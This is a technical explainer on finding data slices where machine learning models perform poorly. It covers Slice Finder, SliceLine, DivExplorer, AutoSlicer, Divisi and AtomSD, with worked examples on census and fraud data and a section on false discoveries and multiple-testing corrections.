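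The best possible model is always calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. A developer can check this within a slice. If the model was 95% confident on average about its answers there but got only 60% of them right, its probabilities could be better. Correcting them would reduce the log loss, though it might not change which answers are wrong. Good calibration doesn't prove that a model can't be improved, because a model that gave everyone in a slice the same probability, equal to the slice's average rate, would be calibrated there but could still miss useful differences between them.

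The mix of labels can also distort a score, as it did for women in the census data, and switching from error rate to AUC doesn't remove the problem. In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) rank slices by how far their AUC falls below that of the whole dataset. They warn that a slice with very few positives or negatives can score highly even if the model isn't exceptionally bad at it. To correct for this, they multiply the score by a balance factor, which is the ratio of the rarer label to the more common one, raised to a power that the user chooses. A slice with 10 positives and 90 negatives has a factor of 0.11 before the power is applied, so it drops well down the list. But the factor also lowers the scores of slices where the model really does fail on a rare label.

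In principle, a program could subtract the unavoidable part of the loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses this idea to train models for groups of patients who have had different medical tests:

excess loss = loss in group − lowest achievable loss in group

Suppose the lowest achievable error rate is 38% in B and 10% in A. Then B has only 10 avoidable errors and A has 200, even though B's error rate is far higher. However, nobody knows the lowest achievable loss for a real slice.

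### Comparing with a second model

If a second model uses the same features and does much better on a slice, at least the difference between the two models' errors was avoidable. Chen and colleagues note that noise is the same for both models and cancels out in the comparison, so a developer doesn't need to estimate it.

Slice Finder can search directly for slices where two models' losses differ. Chung and colleagues suggest replacing the loss on each case with the second model's loss minus the first's, then computing the effect size as before. They intended this for developers checking whether a new model would make any group worse off. SliceLine's score doesn't adapt as easily because it divides by the mean error, and the mean difference in loss between two models can be zero or negative.

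Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, designed a score specifically for comparing two populations within the same slice. Their program, DiffSub, searches for the rule that maximizes

score = size^γ × difference − λ × dependence

The size is an average of the slice's share of each population. The difference measures how far apart the two populations' outcomes are within the slice. The dependence measures how much outcomes within the slice still vary with the features, so the penalty favors slices where this variation is small. The user sets γ and λ. In simulations, DiffSub performed steadily with γ between 0.1 and 0.3, values that give size little weight.

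Xu and Vreeken compared two models by treating their errors as the two populations. They trained a logistic regression and a gradient-boosted tree model on the census data, and DiffSub returned the rule "education is not PhD AND capital gains between 2,609 and 95,725". In this slice the logistic regression was wrong on 20% of people and the tree model on 3%, so about 17 points of the logistic regression's error were avoidable with the same features.

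This slice might not have stood out under an ordinary score, because its 20% error rate isn't much worse than the overall rate of about 15% for the logistic regression that Ding and colleagues trained on the same dataset. Two-thirds of the people in the slice have high incomes, compared with a quarter of the whole dataset, and Xu and Vreeken conclude that the linear model performs poorly where incomes differ most from the general pattern. The type of model probably matters, since trees can split capital gains at any threshold and a logistic regression can't. A developer could test this by grouping capital gains into ranges and retraining the logistic regression.

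The rule is short, but its two conditions may not be equally useful. Few people in the census data have doctorates, so "education is not PhD" probably excludes hardly anyone, and the capital gains condition may determine almost entirely who is in the slice.

This is a single example, and Xu and Vreeken advise treating the slices DiffSub finds as hypotheses that need outside confirmation. A search for the largest difference between two models also tends to exaggerate that difference, so the developer should measure it again on cases the search didn't use.

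A second model that does no better is much weaker evidence. If gradient boosting did as badly as the random forest on people with doctorates, their incomes might still be predictable from a feature missing from the table, or both models might have learned from the same mislabeled examples.

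## How Slice Finder searches for short rules

Chung and colleagues gave Slice Finder two ways to search for weak slices. One checks rules level by level, from short to long, and the other grows a decision tree. Both use the same method to choose which slices to return.

### What counts as an answer

The user chooses k, the number of slices to return, and T, the smallest effect size worth reporting. The user also sets a significance level, which controls how strictly the program screens out gaps that could be due to chance. A slice qualifies if it meets three requirements:

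- Its effect size, which is the gap in average loss relative to the spread of the losses, is at least T.
- The gap is statistically significant.
- No shorter version of its rule, made by deleting one or more conditions, also meets the other two requirements.

Slice Finder sorts the qualifying slices by rule length, with the fewest conditions first. Among rules of the same length, it puts larger slices first, and it uses effect size only to break remaining ties. It then returns the first k slices.

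Under this ordering, a rule with one condition ranks above every rule with two, however many people the longer rule covers. Once a slice's effect size reaches T, how badly the model does on it hardly affects its rank. With T at 0.2, for example, Slice Finder would list three of the census slices described earlier in order of size: men, people with master's degrees, then people with doctorates. The doctorate slice would come last even though it has the largest effect size. With T at 0.4, the value in the main experiments, none of the three would appear.

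An earlier paper, *Slice Finder* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018), ranked slices by size before rule length. Its list of weak census slices placed "capital gain = 0 AND occupation = executive or managerial", with 3,453 people, above "relationship = wife", with 1,406. The later ordering reverses these two because the rule for wives is shorter.

### Searching level by level

Slice Finder first reduces every feature to a limited set of values. It divides numerical features into ranges. If a categorical feature has too many values, it keeps the most common ones and groups the rest as "other values". Every condition in the lattice search then has the form "feature = value".

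The possible rules form a lattice. The first level contains all the rules with one condition, the second all those with two, and so on, and each rule is linked to the rules that add one condition to it. The program starts at the first level and works as follows:

1. It computes the effect size of every slice on the level and puts those below T on a list for expansion.
2. It sorts the remaining slices and tests them for significance one at a time, using α-investing, a procedure that limits false discoveries over a series of tests. Slices that pass join the results, and slices that fail go on the list for expansion.
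3. It stops as soon as it has k results.
4. Otherwise, it builds the next level by adding one condition to each slice on the list. It skips any new slice that lies inside one of the results.

Chung and colleagues illustrate this with three features. A has one possible value, a1; B has two, b1 and b2; and C has one, c1. (Some examples must have no value for A, and some no value for C, or "A = a1" and "C = c1" would each cover the whole dataset.) The user asks for two slices.

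The first level contains "A = a1", "B = b1", "B = b2" and "C = c1". Suppose only "A = a1" reaches T, and it also passes the significance test. It becomes the first result, and the other three go on the list for expansion. On the second level, the program builds "B = b1 AND C = c1" and "B = b2 AND C = c1". It doesn't build "A = a1 AND B = b1", because every example in that slice is already in "A = a1". If "B = b1 AND C = c1" qualifies, the program has found its two slices and stops after measuring six of the 11 possible slices.

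One sentence in the paper mistakenly describes the slices that pass both tests as the ones to expand. According to the pseudocode, the worked example and the stated reasoning, the program expands only slices that fail at least one test.

Skipping longer versions of a qualifying rule can save a lot of work. Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C. (2022), in *AutoSlicer*, tested this idea in a system they developed at Google. On census data, with rules of up to three conditions, a complete search measured 63,861 slices. A search that skipped longer versions of significant slices measured 29,079 and took about half the processor time. The system also skips slices below a minimum size, but they set the minimum to one example, so this accounted for almost none of the saving. They used no effect size threshold. Slice Finder does, and when that threshold, T, is high, fewer slices qualify, so the program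 has to expand more slices.

Sagadeeva and Boehm correctly object that a search which stops after finding k slices can't guarantee that these are the worst ones. Chung and colleagues designed theirs to put slices with shorter rules first and, among rules of the same length, larger slices first. No slice the search hasn't reached can rank above the ones it returned under this ordering, so the disagreement is about the ordering itself.

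Slice Finder expands slices that look fine, so it can reach some failures that a person drilling down would miss. In the earlier example with three yes-or-no features, every slice of one or two conditions looks ordinary, but Slice Finder would continue to three conditions unless it had already found k slices elsewhere. The weak three-condition slices each have an effect size of only about 0.29, though, so the user would need to set T below that.

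### Growing a tree instead

Slice Finder can also search with a decision tree trained to separate the examples the model got wrong from those it got right. Training starts with the whole dataset and repeatedly splits groups in two, each time using the split that best separates the two kinds of examples. Every group is a slice, and its rule consists of all the splits that lead to it. Slice Finder then searches the tree level by level, with the same requirements and ordering as before.

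The tree can choose its own thresholds for numerical features, and it can use conditions such as "marital status is not married", which the lattice search doesn't allow. But the groups at any level of a tree never overlap, so if two weak slices share some of their examples, the tree can find at most one of them. If the first split is on marital status, every later rule includes a condition on marital status, so the tree can't produce a one-condition rule about education or occupation.

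Rules also get longer as the tree gets deeper, and the tree often has to go deep to find enough slices. On the census data, the tree search was faster than the lattice search when the user asked for fewer than five slices, but slower for five or more, because it had to go through many more levels. It would also do poorly on the three yes-or-no features, since no first split separates the errors at all.

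### Weak slices planted on purpose

Nobody knows the true weak slices in a real dataset, so Chung and colleagues planted some in synthetic data. The data had two features, and the model initially classified every example correctly. They then chose random slices, each defined by a value of one feature or values of both, and flipped each label in those slices with a probability of 50%. The model was then right about half the time inside the planted slices and every time outside them.

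Each search's score measures how well the examples in the slices it returned match those in the planted slices. Precision is the share of returned examples that were in planted slices, and recall is the share of planted examples that the search returned. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

Chung and colleagues found that the lattice search consistently scored higher than the tree, and they attribute this to its ability to find overlapping slices. Clusters from k-means scored far lower than either, even though only the clusters that reached T were counted. The results were similar when they planted slices in the census data, but the lattice search and the tree both scored lower there. This was partly because the data already contained weak slices, which counted as mistakes when a search returned them.

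The synthetic test favored the lattice search to some extent, because the planted slices were defined by exactly the kind of rule it looks for. The score also doesn't measure how readable the rules are. A tree that cut a planted slice into four pieces and described each with five conditions could still get a perfect score. Because the flipped labels were random, even a better model could not have avoided the planted errors. The experiment therefore tested whether a search can locate a weak group, but not whether its rule would help anyone understand or fix the weakness.

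### Ten rules for the census model

Chung and colleagues also listed the top five slices that each search found in the original census data. "Married" in the table means married to a civilian spouse.

| Search | Rule | Conditions | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | Married | 1 | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Lattice | Relationship = husband | 1 | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Lattice | Relationship = wife | 1 | 1,406 | 0.46 |
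| Lattice | Capital gain = 3,103 | 1 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Lattice | Capital gain = 4,386 | 1 | 67 | 0.94 |
| Tree | Married | 1 | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Tree | Not married, capital gain at least 7,298, capital gain below 8,614, no bachelor's degree | 4 | 7 | 0.58 |
| Tree | Not married, capital gain below 7,298, at least a bachelor's degree, aged 28 or over, works 44 hours a week or more | 5 | 855 | 0.43 |
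| Tree | Not married, capital gain below 7,298, at least a bachelor's degree, aged under 28, capital loss at least 2,231 | 5 | 5 | 1.07 |
| Tree | Not married, capital gain below 7,298, at least a bachelor's degree, aged 28 or over, works under 44 hours a week, professional degree or doctorate | 6 | 101 | 0.47 |

The rules from the lattice search are much easier to read, but a developer learns little more from the top three than from the first one alone. There are 13,869 husbands and wives in total and 14,065 married people, so these must be largely the same people. Slice Finder keeps all three rules because it compares the rules and not the people they cover, and "relationship = husband" isn't a longer version of "married".

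The other two rules each pick out one exact amount of capital gain, and together they cover 161 people. This is weak evidence for Chung and colleagues' conclusion that the model tends to do badly on people with high capital gains.

The rest of the lattice list may be even less useful. According to Chung and colleagues, the search reached two-condition rules only when they asked for at least 70 slices, so about 70 one-condition slices must have qualified. These are listed from largest to smallest, so if T was the same as for the table, those from sixth place onward have at most 67 people each. They still rank above every two-condition slice. The 3,453 executives and managers without capital gains were fourth on the earlier paper's list. With the new ordering, a developer would have to get past dozens of tiny groups to reach them, if they still qualified.

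In the tree's list, every rule after the first includes "not married" because the tree split on marital status first. The second slice, with seven people, ranks above the third, with 855, because its rule is shorter. The largest effect size belongs to a slice of five people, where it could easily be due to chance. Chung and colleagues skipped the significance test in this comparison and treated every slice as significant.

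Counting conditions slightly overstates how complicated the tree's rules are. The second rule's limits on capital gain form a single range, and "at least a bachelor's degree" is redundant in a rule that also requires a professional degree or doctorate. Even with these simplifications, each of the four long rules still has at least three conditions.

Unlike the lattice's top five, the long rules point to unmarried people aged 28 or over who have degrees, and especially to the 855 who also work long hours. The earlier paper's list showed a similar pattern among people with no capital gains, where the weak slices included managers and people working 50 or 60 hours a week. The longer rules suggest that the model may be unsure about people whose incomes are likely to be near the $50,000 cut-off, though no rule in either list establishes this.

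### Credit card fraud

The tree had more trouble with a dataset of credit card transactions. Only 492 of the 284,000 transactions were fraudulent, so Chung and colleagues kept these and an equal number of legitimate ones, 984 in total. The tree found one large weak slice near the top, but then had to go through many levels to find more. It found seven at most, because the remaining groups were too small to split.

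However, the tree can do better than the lattice search on numerical features. In the earlier *Slice Finder* paper, the tree's largest slice in the fraud data was "V4 at least 0.76", which covered 568 transactions and had an effect size of 0.82. The lattice search's largest slices covered 99. It had cut each feature into ranges, apparently ten with equal numbers of transactions, so no one-condition slice could be much larger than a tenth of the 984 transactions, or about 98. The tree could put its threshold anywhere, so it found a short rule for a much bigger group.

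Neither search produced rules that an outsider could understand, because the dataset's publishers had replaced most feature names with codes. "V14 from −3.69 to −1.00" is a single condition, but a developer who doesn't know what V14 measures can't guess why the model fails there. Chung and colleagues describe these rules as harder to interpret, though still reasonable. Their table also lists the lattice rules as having two to five conditions, but the rules printed beside those numbers have only one or two.

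### Searching a sample

The running time of both searches grows almost in proportion to the number of examples, so a developer can save time by searching a sample. Chung and colleagues compared the slices found in samples of the census data with those found in the full dataset. With 1/128 of the data, both searches had a relative accuracy of 0.88 and ran about a hundred times faster.

That figure is impressive for a sample of about 234 people, but it probably reflects the largest slices. If relative accuracy counts examples, as the other accuracy score does, finding the married slice again would raise the score a lot. On average, such a sample would include fewer than one of the 94 people with a capital gain of 3,103, so the search could hardly find that slice.

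The earlier paper used a stricter test, counting how many of the top ten slices from the full data reappeared in the top ten from a sample. With a 10% sample, the lattice search found more than half of them. The tree found none at any sample size, because its thresholds changed each time. The tree procedure also changed between the two papers, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that a tree can pick out roughly the same people from one sample to the next but describe them with different rules. A developer should be wary of reading much into a threshold such as "aged 28 or over".

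### Choosing the threshold

Results also depend heavily on T. In the earlier paper, "sex = male" had an effect size of 0.47 and was first in the list of weak slices. In the later paper, its effect size was 0.28, below the same threshold of 0.4, so it was no longer listed. Since the average losses for men and women had barely changed, the spread of the losses must have been larger in the later calculation, but neither paper explains why.

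The threshold can also affect which conditions appear in a rule. In the earlier paper, "Education = Masters" covered enough people and had an effect size of 0.40, but it didn't make the list, presumably because the unrounded value was just below the threshold. Adding "capital gain = 0" removed a couple of hundred people and raised the effect size to 0.47, and the longer rule made the list. A developer might take the extra condition as a clue about people with master's degrees, when the shorter rule had missed the threshold by less than 0.01. The list also included "capital gain = 0 AND education-num = 14", which covers the same 1,368 people because 14 is the dataset's code for a master's degree.

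Users may find it hard to choose T, so Chung and colleagues let them adjust it with a slider. Another slider changes k. The screen plots each slice by size and effect size, next to a sortable table. Hovering over a point shows the slice's rule and figures, and selecting points highlights the same slices in the table.

When the user lowers T, the program can pick the new top slices from those it has already measured. Raising T may require more searching, because some slices no longer qualify and the program has to check the longer versions of their rules, which it skipped the first time.

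Slice Finder is easy to confuse with SliceLine's *Slicefinder*, a class in a Python package that runs SliceLine's search instead. Sagadeeva and Boehm write that Google apparently added a form of Slice Finder to TensorFlow Model Analysis.

Chung and colleagues treat a rule with fewer conditions as easier to interpret, and they themselves judged how readable the census and fraud rules were. They left for future work a user study of how much the slices help people explain and debug models, as well as better ways to divide numerical features and merge similar slices.

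## Exact and approximate search over larger rule spaces

Longer rules can describe failures more exactly, but there are far more of them to check. Sivaraman and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 100 features that each have two values, which allows more than 1.3 million rules of up to three conditions. Most of these have three conditions, because there are 161,700 ways to choose three features and eight ways to choose their values. Each further condition multiplies the number again:

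| Conditions | Rules of exactly this length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 19,800 |
| 3 | 1,293,600 |
| 4 | 62,739,600 |
| 5 | 2,409,200,640 |

Slice Finder limits its search by stopping once it has found enough slices with short rules. Some later programs skip rules that provably can't be among the best. Others check only part of the lattice, so they may miss some of the best rules.

### Discarding whole branches

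SliceLine searches level by level and is guaranteed to return the k highest-scoring slices. It doesn't have to measure every slice, because adding a condition never increases a slice's size or total error. Average error, which is total error divided by size, can still rise, so a short rule with a low score may have a longer version with a high one.

Sagadeeva and Boehm deal with this by calculating the highest score that a rule or any longer version of it could reach. A rule's parents are the rules made by deleting one of its conditions. A rule can't match more cases than its smallest parent, or more errors than the parent with the fewest errors. Its score would be highest if it matched all those errors and as few correctly handled cases as the minimum size allows. If even that score is too low, the program discards the rule and all its longer versions without testing them on the data.

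SliceLine's score can be rearranged to show why the calculation is quick. With c for error coverage and f for the slice's share of the data,

score = (αc − (1 − α)) / f − (2α − 1)

If c stays fixed, the score either always rises or always falls as f grows, so the program needs to check only a few possible sizes.

Take the earlier model with 1,000 errors on 10,000 cases, an α of 0.95 and a minimum size of 100. Suppose the user wants one slice, and the best so far is slice B, with a score of 1.90. Four other conditions define these slices:

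- P has 3,000 cases and 300 errors.
- Q has 900 cases and 120 errors.
- R has 800 cases and 80 errors.
- S has 700 cases and 60 errors.

The program can now decide which combinations with P are worth measuring:

| Rule | Most cases possible | Most errors possible | Best imaginable slice | Its score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P AND Q | 900 | 120 | 120 cases, 120 errors | 4.43 | Measure |
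| P AND R | 800 | 80 | 100 cases, 80 errors | 1.70 | Discard, since B has 1.90 |
| P AND S | 700 | 60 | 100 cases, 60 errors | −0.20 | Discard, since the score is negative |

The real score of "P AND Q" is probably far from 4.43, but the program can't confirm that without measuring it. Discarding a rule also eliminates the longer rules that extend it. The program discards "P AND Q AND R" immediately because it has already discarded its parent, "P AND R".

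This search can find failures that don't show up in slices with fewer conditions. In the earlier example with three yes-or-no features, each weak three-condition slice scores 0.28 at this α, but no slice with one or two conditions scores above zero.

Sagadeeva and Boehm tested how much these shortcuts matter on a table of 397 salaries with five features, after doubling its rows and columns. Each kind of pruning reduced the number of slices the program had to measure. The program must also remove duplicates, since it can build the same three-condition rule from three pairs of two-condition rules. Without pruning or removing duplicates, the search ran out of memory after four levels, even on a machine with 768 gigabytes.

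### Measuring many slices with one multiplication

SliceLine measures the remaining rules in batches. It turns the data into a table of zeros and ones, with a column for each condition, and writes each rule as a row of zeros and ones in the same way. Multiplying the two tables counts how many of a rule's conditions each example meets. Here are four people and two rules:

| Person | Male | Female | Bachelors | Masters | Count for "male AND Masters" | Count for "female AND Bachelors" |
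|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both rules have two conditions, so a count of 2 means that the person belongs to the slice. The program changes each 2 to a 1 and every other count to 0. The sum of a column is then the slice's size. Multiplying each entry by that person's loss before adding gives the total error. If X is the data, S the rules, L their length and e the list of losses, then

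M = 1 where XSᵀ = L, and 0 elsewhere

sizes = column sums of M

total errors = eᵀM

SliceLine's whole search takes only 200 to 300 lines of code because machine learning systems already multiply large matrices quickly and can divide the work among many processors. By default, it handles 16 rules at a time, because the table of counts for all the rules at once could take up too much memory.

### Where exact search succeeds and where it stalls

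On 32,561 rows of the census income data, SliceLine took 5.6 seconds to search rules of up to three conditions. With no limit on length, it ran out of candidates after rules of 12 conditions, out of a possible 14, and no run on this data took more than 68 seconds. Chung and colleagues reported more than 100 seconds for a lattice search on the census data, but their search used a single worker and solved a different problem. The software also matters a great deal, since the same SliceLine search of up to three conditions took 200 seconds when written in R.

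The largest test used one day of click records from the advertising company Criteo, with 192 million rows and 39 features. Sagadeeva and Boehm searched rules of up to six conditions in about 42 minutes on a cluster with 12 worker machines. The features had so many values that they gave 75.6 million possible conditions, but the minimum slice size eliminated all but 209. At the usual minimum of 1%, a slice needs 1.9 million rows, so this search would miss a failure affecting a million rows. The number of candidates was still growing when the search stopped, from 8,801 at level five to 13,248 at level six.

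Three smaller datasets were harder. Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three conditions on KDD98, which has 469 features, and on Covtype, which describes forest land. They had to stop at four on USCensus, which has 2.5 million census records and is separate from the income data. KDD98 has thousands of conditions that cover enough records to keep, while Covtype and USCensus have groups of strongly correlated features.

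Pruning by size works poorly when columns are correlated, because adding a condition to a rule may remove hardly any cases. Suppose ten columns record nearly the same fact, and the same 30% of cases satisfy a condition on each. Those ten conditions form 1,023 different rules, all covering about 30% of the data, so the program can't discard any of them for being too small. A developer learns nothing new from the longer rules, since they cover the same cases as the shorter ones.

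Developers often change their data and search again. In *Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates*, Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm (2025) reuse information from earlier searches to discard more rules. They report searches up to ten times faster than a full SliceLine search.

### Keeping every slice above a minimum size

SliceLine's pruning depends on its particular score. DivExplorer prunes only the slices that are too small. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis explain in *Looking for Trouble* (2021) that they can't prune by divergence because a longer rule may have higher or lower divergence than a shorter one.

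Algorithms for frequent itemset mining find every combination of conditions above a minimum size. DivExplorer extends them to count outcomes at the same time. In the COMPAS data, for example, a slice might contain 20 people the risk score wrongly flagged, 40 it correctly left unflagged and 40 who did reoffend. The three counts give a size of 100, and the first two give a false positive rate of 20/60, or 33%. The algorithm needs the size anyway, so computing the rate as well takes little extra work.

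Pastor and colleagues prove that the resulting list includes every slice above the minimum size, with its correct divergence. Slice Finder's list isn't complete in this sense because its search skips longer versions of a rule that already qualifies, even if the model does worse on them.

They also built an artificial dataset with 50,000 rows and ten yes-or-no features. The classifier was wrong half the time when the first three features were all "yes" or all "no". Individually, conditions on those features had less divergence than some conditions on irrelevant features, so a developer looking only at single conditions would have investigated the wrong features first. A complete search still finds the three-condition slices where the errors are.

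The search is fast on tables with few features. In their shorter paper on ranking and classification, Pastor and colleagues report that DivExplorer can find 100,000 slices and compute their divergence in about a dozen seconds. That list is too long to read in full, so the user still has to rank or filter it.

DivExplorer's only required setting is the minimum slice size, which also limits rule length. In the artificial dataset, each condition on a new feature roughly halves the slice. Six conditions leave about 1.6% of the rows and seven leave 0.8%, so with a minimum of 1%, no rule can have more than six conditions.

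### Following the most promising slices

AutoSlicer, the Google system built by Liu and colleagues, divides the work among many machines. For each rule an example satisfies, the system records the rule, the model's prediction and the true label. It then groups these records by rule and computes the chosen measure for each group. This allows measures such as AUC, which SliceLine can't use because they aren't averages over individual examples. AutoSlicer also recalculates each result on random resamples of the data (20 in the experiments) to estimate how much the result could vary by chance.

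Skipping longer versions of significant slices roughly halved AutoSlicer's processor time on census data, but that saving wasn't enough for larger problems. Liu and colleagues therefore added a search that doesn't visit every remaining rule. After measuring all the one-condition slices, it puts those that aren't significant in a queue, with the lowest p-values first. A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The program extends the slices at the front of the queue, up to a set number of new candidates per round, and then updates the queue.

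Five rounds of the priority search on the census data took about an eighth of the processor time of a complete search. On an electricity dataset, they took about a third of the time and found 302 significant slices, compared with 317 for the complete search. On two larger datasets, of traffic stops and insurance customers, the complete search couldn't finish in eight hours, but the priority search finished and found 146 and 369 significant slices, respectively.

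These counts don't measure exactly how much the shortcut misses. On the census data, it found 374 significant slices while the complete search found only 303, a difference Liu and colleagues attribute to the random resampling. The shortcut assumes that a weak slice lies inside broader slices that already look somewhat suspicious. It could rank a failure like the one in Pastor and colleagues' artificial dataset so low that the rounds run out before the search reaches it.

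### Starting from sampled examples

Divisi restricts its search to rules that a small sample of examples satisfies. With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. It picks 100 examples at random. The user can tell it to pick only from the model's errors.
2. For each example, it scores every one-condition rule that the example satisfies.
3. It keeps the best 50 rules and extends each with every other condition that the example satisfies. It drops slices with less than 1% of the data.
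4. It repeats the third step until the rules have three conditions, then ranks all the slices it has measured.

This is a beam search, and the 50 rules are the beam. If the user has chosen several scores, Divisi keeps the best 50 rules for each.

The chance of sampling an example from a slice depends on the slice's share of the data, not on the dataset's size. A sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including an example from a slice with 1% of the cases, and a 99% chance for a slice with 5%. If we sample only from the errors, the chance depends instead on error coverage, the slice's share of the errors. Slice C in the running example has 1% of the cases but 6% of the errors, so its chance would rise from 63% to 99.8%.

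But the shorter versions of the rule also have to make it into the beam, and Divisi may drop them if they look ordinary.

The method saves the most measurements when there are many features. With 2,000 two-valued features, there are about 10.7 billion rules of up to three conditions. Using one score, Divisi would measure at most about 202,000 of them per sampled example, or 20 million in total. With 100 features, it would measure at most about a million of the 1.3 million possible rules.

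Sivaraman and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. On census data with 12 features and an airline survey with 22, Divisi took about as long as a complete lattice search. On 200,000 Yelp reviews with 2,000 word-based features, it was up to a hundred times faster, while a frequent itemset search needed too much memory to run. Divisi also searched 75,000 rows of language model prompts and responses, with 5,000 features, in about six seconds.

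Recall here is the share of the complete search's top slices that Divisi also returned. It generally rose when Divisi sampled more examples and when the minimum slice size was larger. A developer who wants to find small slices therefore needs a bigger sample and a longer search.

### The best group at every size

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published their proof that the most unusual group at any minimum size needs at most one partial region. It applies to Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is different from DivExplorer's divergence. KL divergence compares all the outcomes in a group with those in the whole dataset:

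KL divergence = sum over outcomes of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is an outcome's share of the group and q its share of the dataset. KL divergence can be large when the model does unusually well on a group, as well as when it does unusually badly. If the overall error rate is 10%, a group with no errors has about the same KL divergence as a group with an error rate of 26%. A developer looking for weaknesses would have to filter out the groups on which the model does well.

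The proof starts with a group that contains only part of each of two regions. Suppose the developer adds some of one region and removes the same amount of the other, so the group's total size stays the same. KL divergence is convex, meaning its graph curves upward as the mix changes, so it is highest at one end of the range of possible swaps, where one of the two regions is completely in or completely out. Repeating the argument leaves at most one partial region.

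This assumes that the data divides into uniform regions and that the distribution of outcomes in each is known exactly. With real data, a program has to estimate both. Yang and colleagues also prove that choosing the best combination of regions is NP-hard, so nobody knows an exact method that stays fast on every dataset. Their program, AtomSD, learns the regions with a decision tree. It then adds, removes or trims regions until no single change improves the result, so it can stop short of the best combination.

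When the metric is a plain error rate, finding the regions is still hard, but choosing among them is easy. The developer takes the region with the highest error rate, then the next highest, and so on until the group is large enough.

Yang and colleagues tested AtomSD on 19 datasets with numerical outcomes, using five minimum group sizes from 50 to 300 training examples. It found the most unusual group in 78 of the 95 combinations. This partly reflects how the comparison was run, because the competing methods used their default settings and scored zero if they returned no group of the required size. But AtomSD also did best on 14 of the 19 datasets when the minimum was 50, where the competitors failed less often. The outcomes were quantities in the data rather than a model's errors, so AtomSD's value for debugging remains to be tested.

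### Limits on rule length

Most of these programs limit rules to three or four conditions, largely for computational reasons. Kahng and colleagues limited MLCube's precomputed rules to four features for speed. Sagadeeva and Boehm stopped at three or four conditions on the datasets where going further was impractical, and the open-source package that implements their search has a default limit of four. Sivaraman and colleagues list Divisi's limit of three among the settings that control how approximate the search is.

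Liu and colleagues set a maximum rule length to limit the number of candidates. They also say that longer rules are harder to interpret, but they give no evidence of where the difficulty begins. A limit of three conditions is not evidence that people can't use five, or that models rarely fail in ways that take five to describe. If a search with this limit finds nothing, a rule with four conditions may still describe a weak slice. On a table as small as the census data, a developer can remove the limit and check in about a minute.

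## Telling real weaknesses from chance findings

A search with no limit on rule length will nearly always find a slice that looks weak, even if the model has no real weak spots. The test data is only a sample, so a model that is wrong on 10% of cases of every kind will have a higher error rate in some slices and a lower one in others. A false discovery is a slice that looks weak only by chance.

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for one in 20 slices that have no real weakness. Chung and colleagues point out that the risk of a false alarm grows quickly with the number of tests. The chance of at least one is 34% (1 − 0.95^8) with eight independent tests and over 99% with 100.

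False alarms can also make up a large share of the findings. In *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016) describe a hypothetical analyst who tests 100 possible patterns, ten of which are real, with an 80% chance of detecting each real one. The analyst would find about eight real patterns and four or five false ones.

Liu and colleagues tested 30,000 slices of their electricity data at the 1% level and found 317 significant ones, excluding longer versions of significant rules. They describe no correction for the number of tests. If the model had no weak slices, up to 300 would still pass on average. Slices overlap, so the tests aren't independent, but this doesn't change the average number of false alarms. Many of the 317 may be real weaknesses, but we can't tell which from the list.

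Exploring by hand carries the same risk. In a small study by Zhao and colleagues, everyone who explored census data found several "insights" within minutes, and almost nobody checked whether the differences could be due to chance. Their tool, AWARE, counts every chart with a filter as a test unless the user says otherwise. By that standard, the 29 one-condition rows in MLCube Explorer would count as 29 tests before the user clicked anything.

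### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

Suppose 100 separate slices contain 100 cases each, and the model's true error rate is 10% on all of them. The worst slice will typically have about 18 errors. A developer who measures that slice again on 100 fresh cases should expect about 10 errors.

Even when the slice at the top of the list really is weak, its measured error rate tends to be too high, because a slice is more likely to rank first if luck has pushed its error rate up. If the developer retrains the model and tests it on new data, the error rate in that slice may fall from 18% to 10%, making the repair look successful even if retraining changed nothing.

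### Welch's t-test

Slice Finder uses Welch's t-test to judge whether the gap between a slice and its counterpart could be due to chance:

t = (average loss in slice − average loss in counterpart) / √(variance in slice / slice size + variance in counterpart / counterpart size)

Unlike the effect size, t depends directly on the number of examples, so the same gap gives a larger t in a larger slice. The program converts t into a p-value, which is the chance of getting a t at least this large if the model were no worse on the slice than elsewhere. The test suits slices because it allows the two groups to differ in size and variance.

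The earlier model made 1,000 errors on 10,000 cases. A slice with 30 errors in 100 cases has a t of 4.4 and a p-value below 0.0001. A slice with three errors in ten cases has the same error rate, but its t is only 1.4 and its p-value about 0.10.

The test is unreliable on the smallest slices. If the loss is 0 or 1 and the model gets all three cases in a slice wrong, the variance in the slice is zero and t is about 300. The p-value is practically zero, although a model with a 10% error rate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting three given cases wrong. Log losses rarely have a variance of exactly zero, but three examples are too few to estimate it well. A minimum slice size is therefore useful even when the program tests for significance.

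### Correcting for many tests

Suppose a program tests eight slices, from largest to smallest, and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.014, 0.20, 0.017, 0.60, 0.04, 0.35 and 0.80. Four are below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here the limit becomes 0.05/8, or 0.00625, and only the first slice passes. The correction keeps the chance of at least one false discovery to 5% or less, but it misses many real weaknesses when there are thousands of tests.

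The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false discoveries among the slices reported. It works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 1/8 of 0.05, the next with 2/8 of 0.05, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit. Accept that slice and all those before it.

The sorted p-values begin 0.001, 0.014, 0.017 and 0.04, and their limits are 0.00625, 0.0125, 0.01875 and 0.025. The last p-value within its limit is 0.017, so the procedure accepts the first three slices, even though 0.014 is over its limit.

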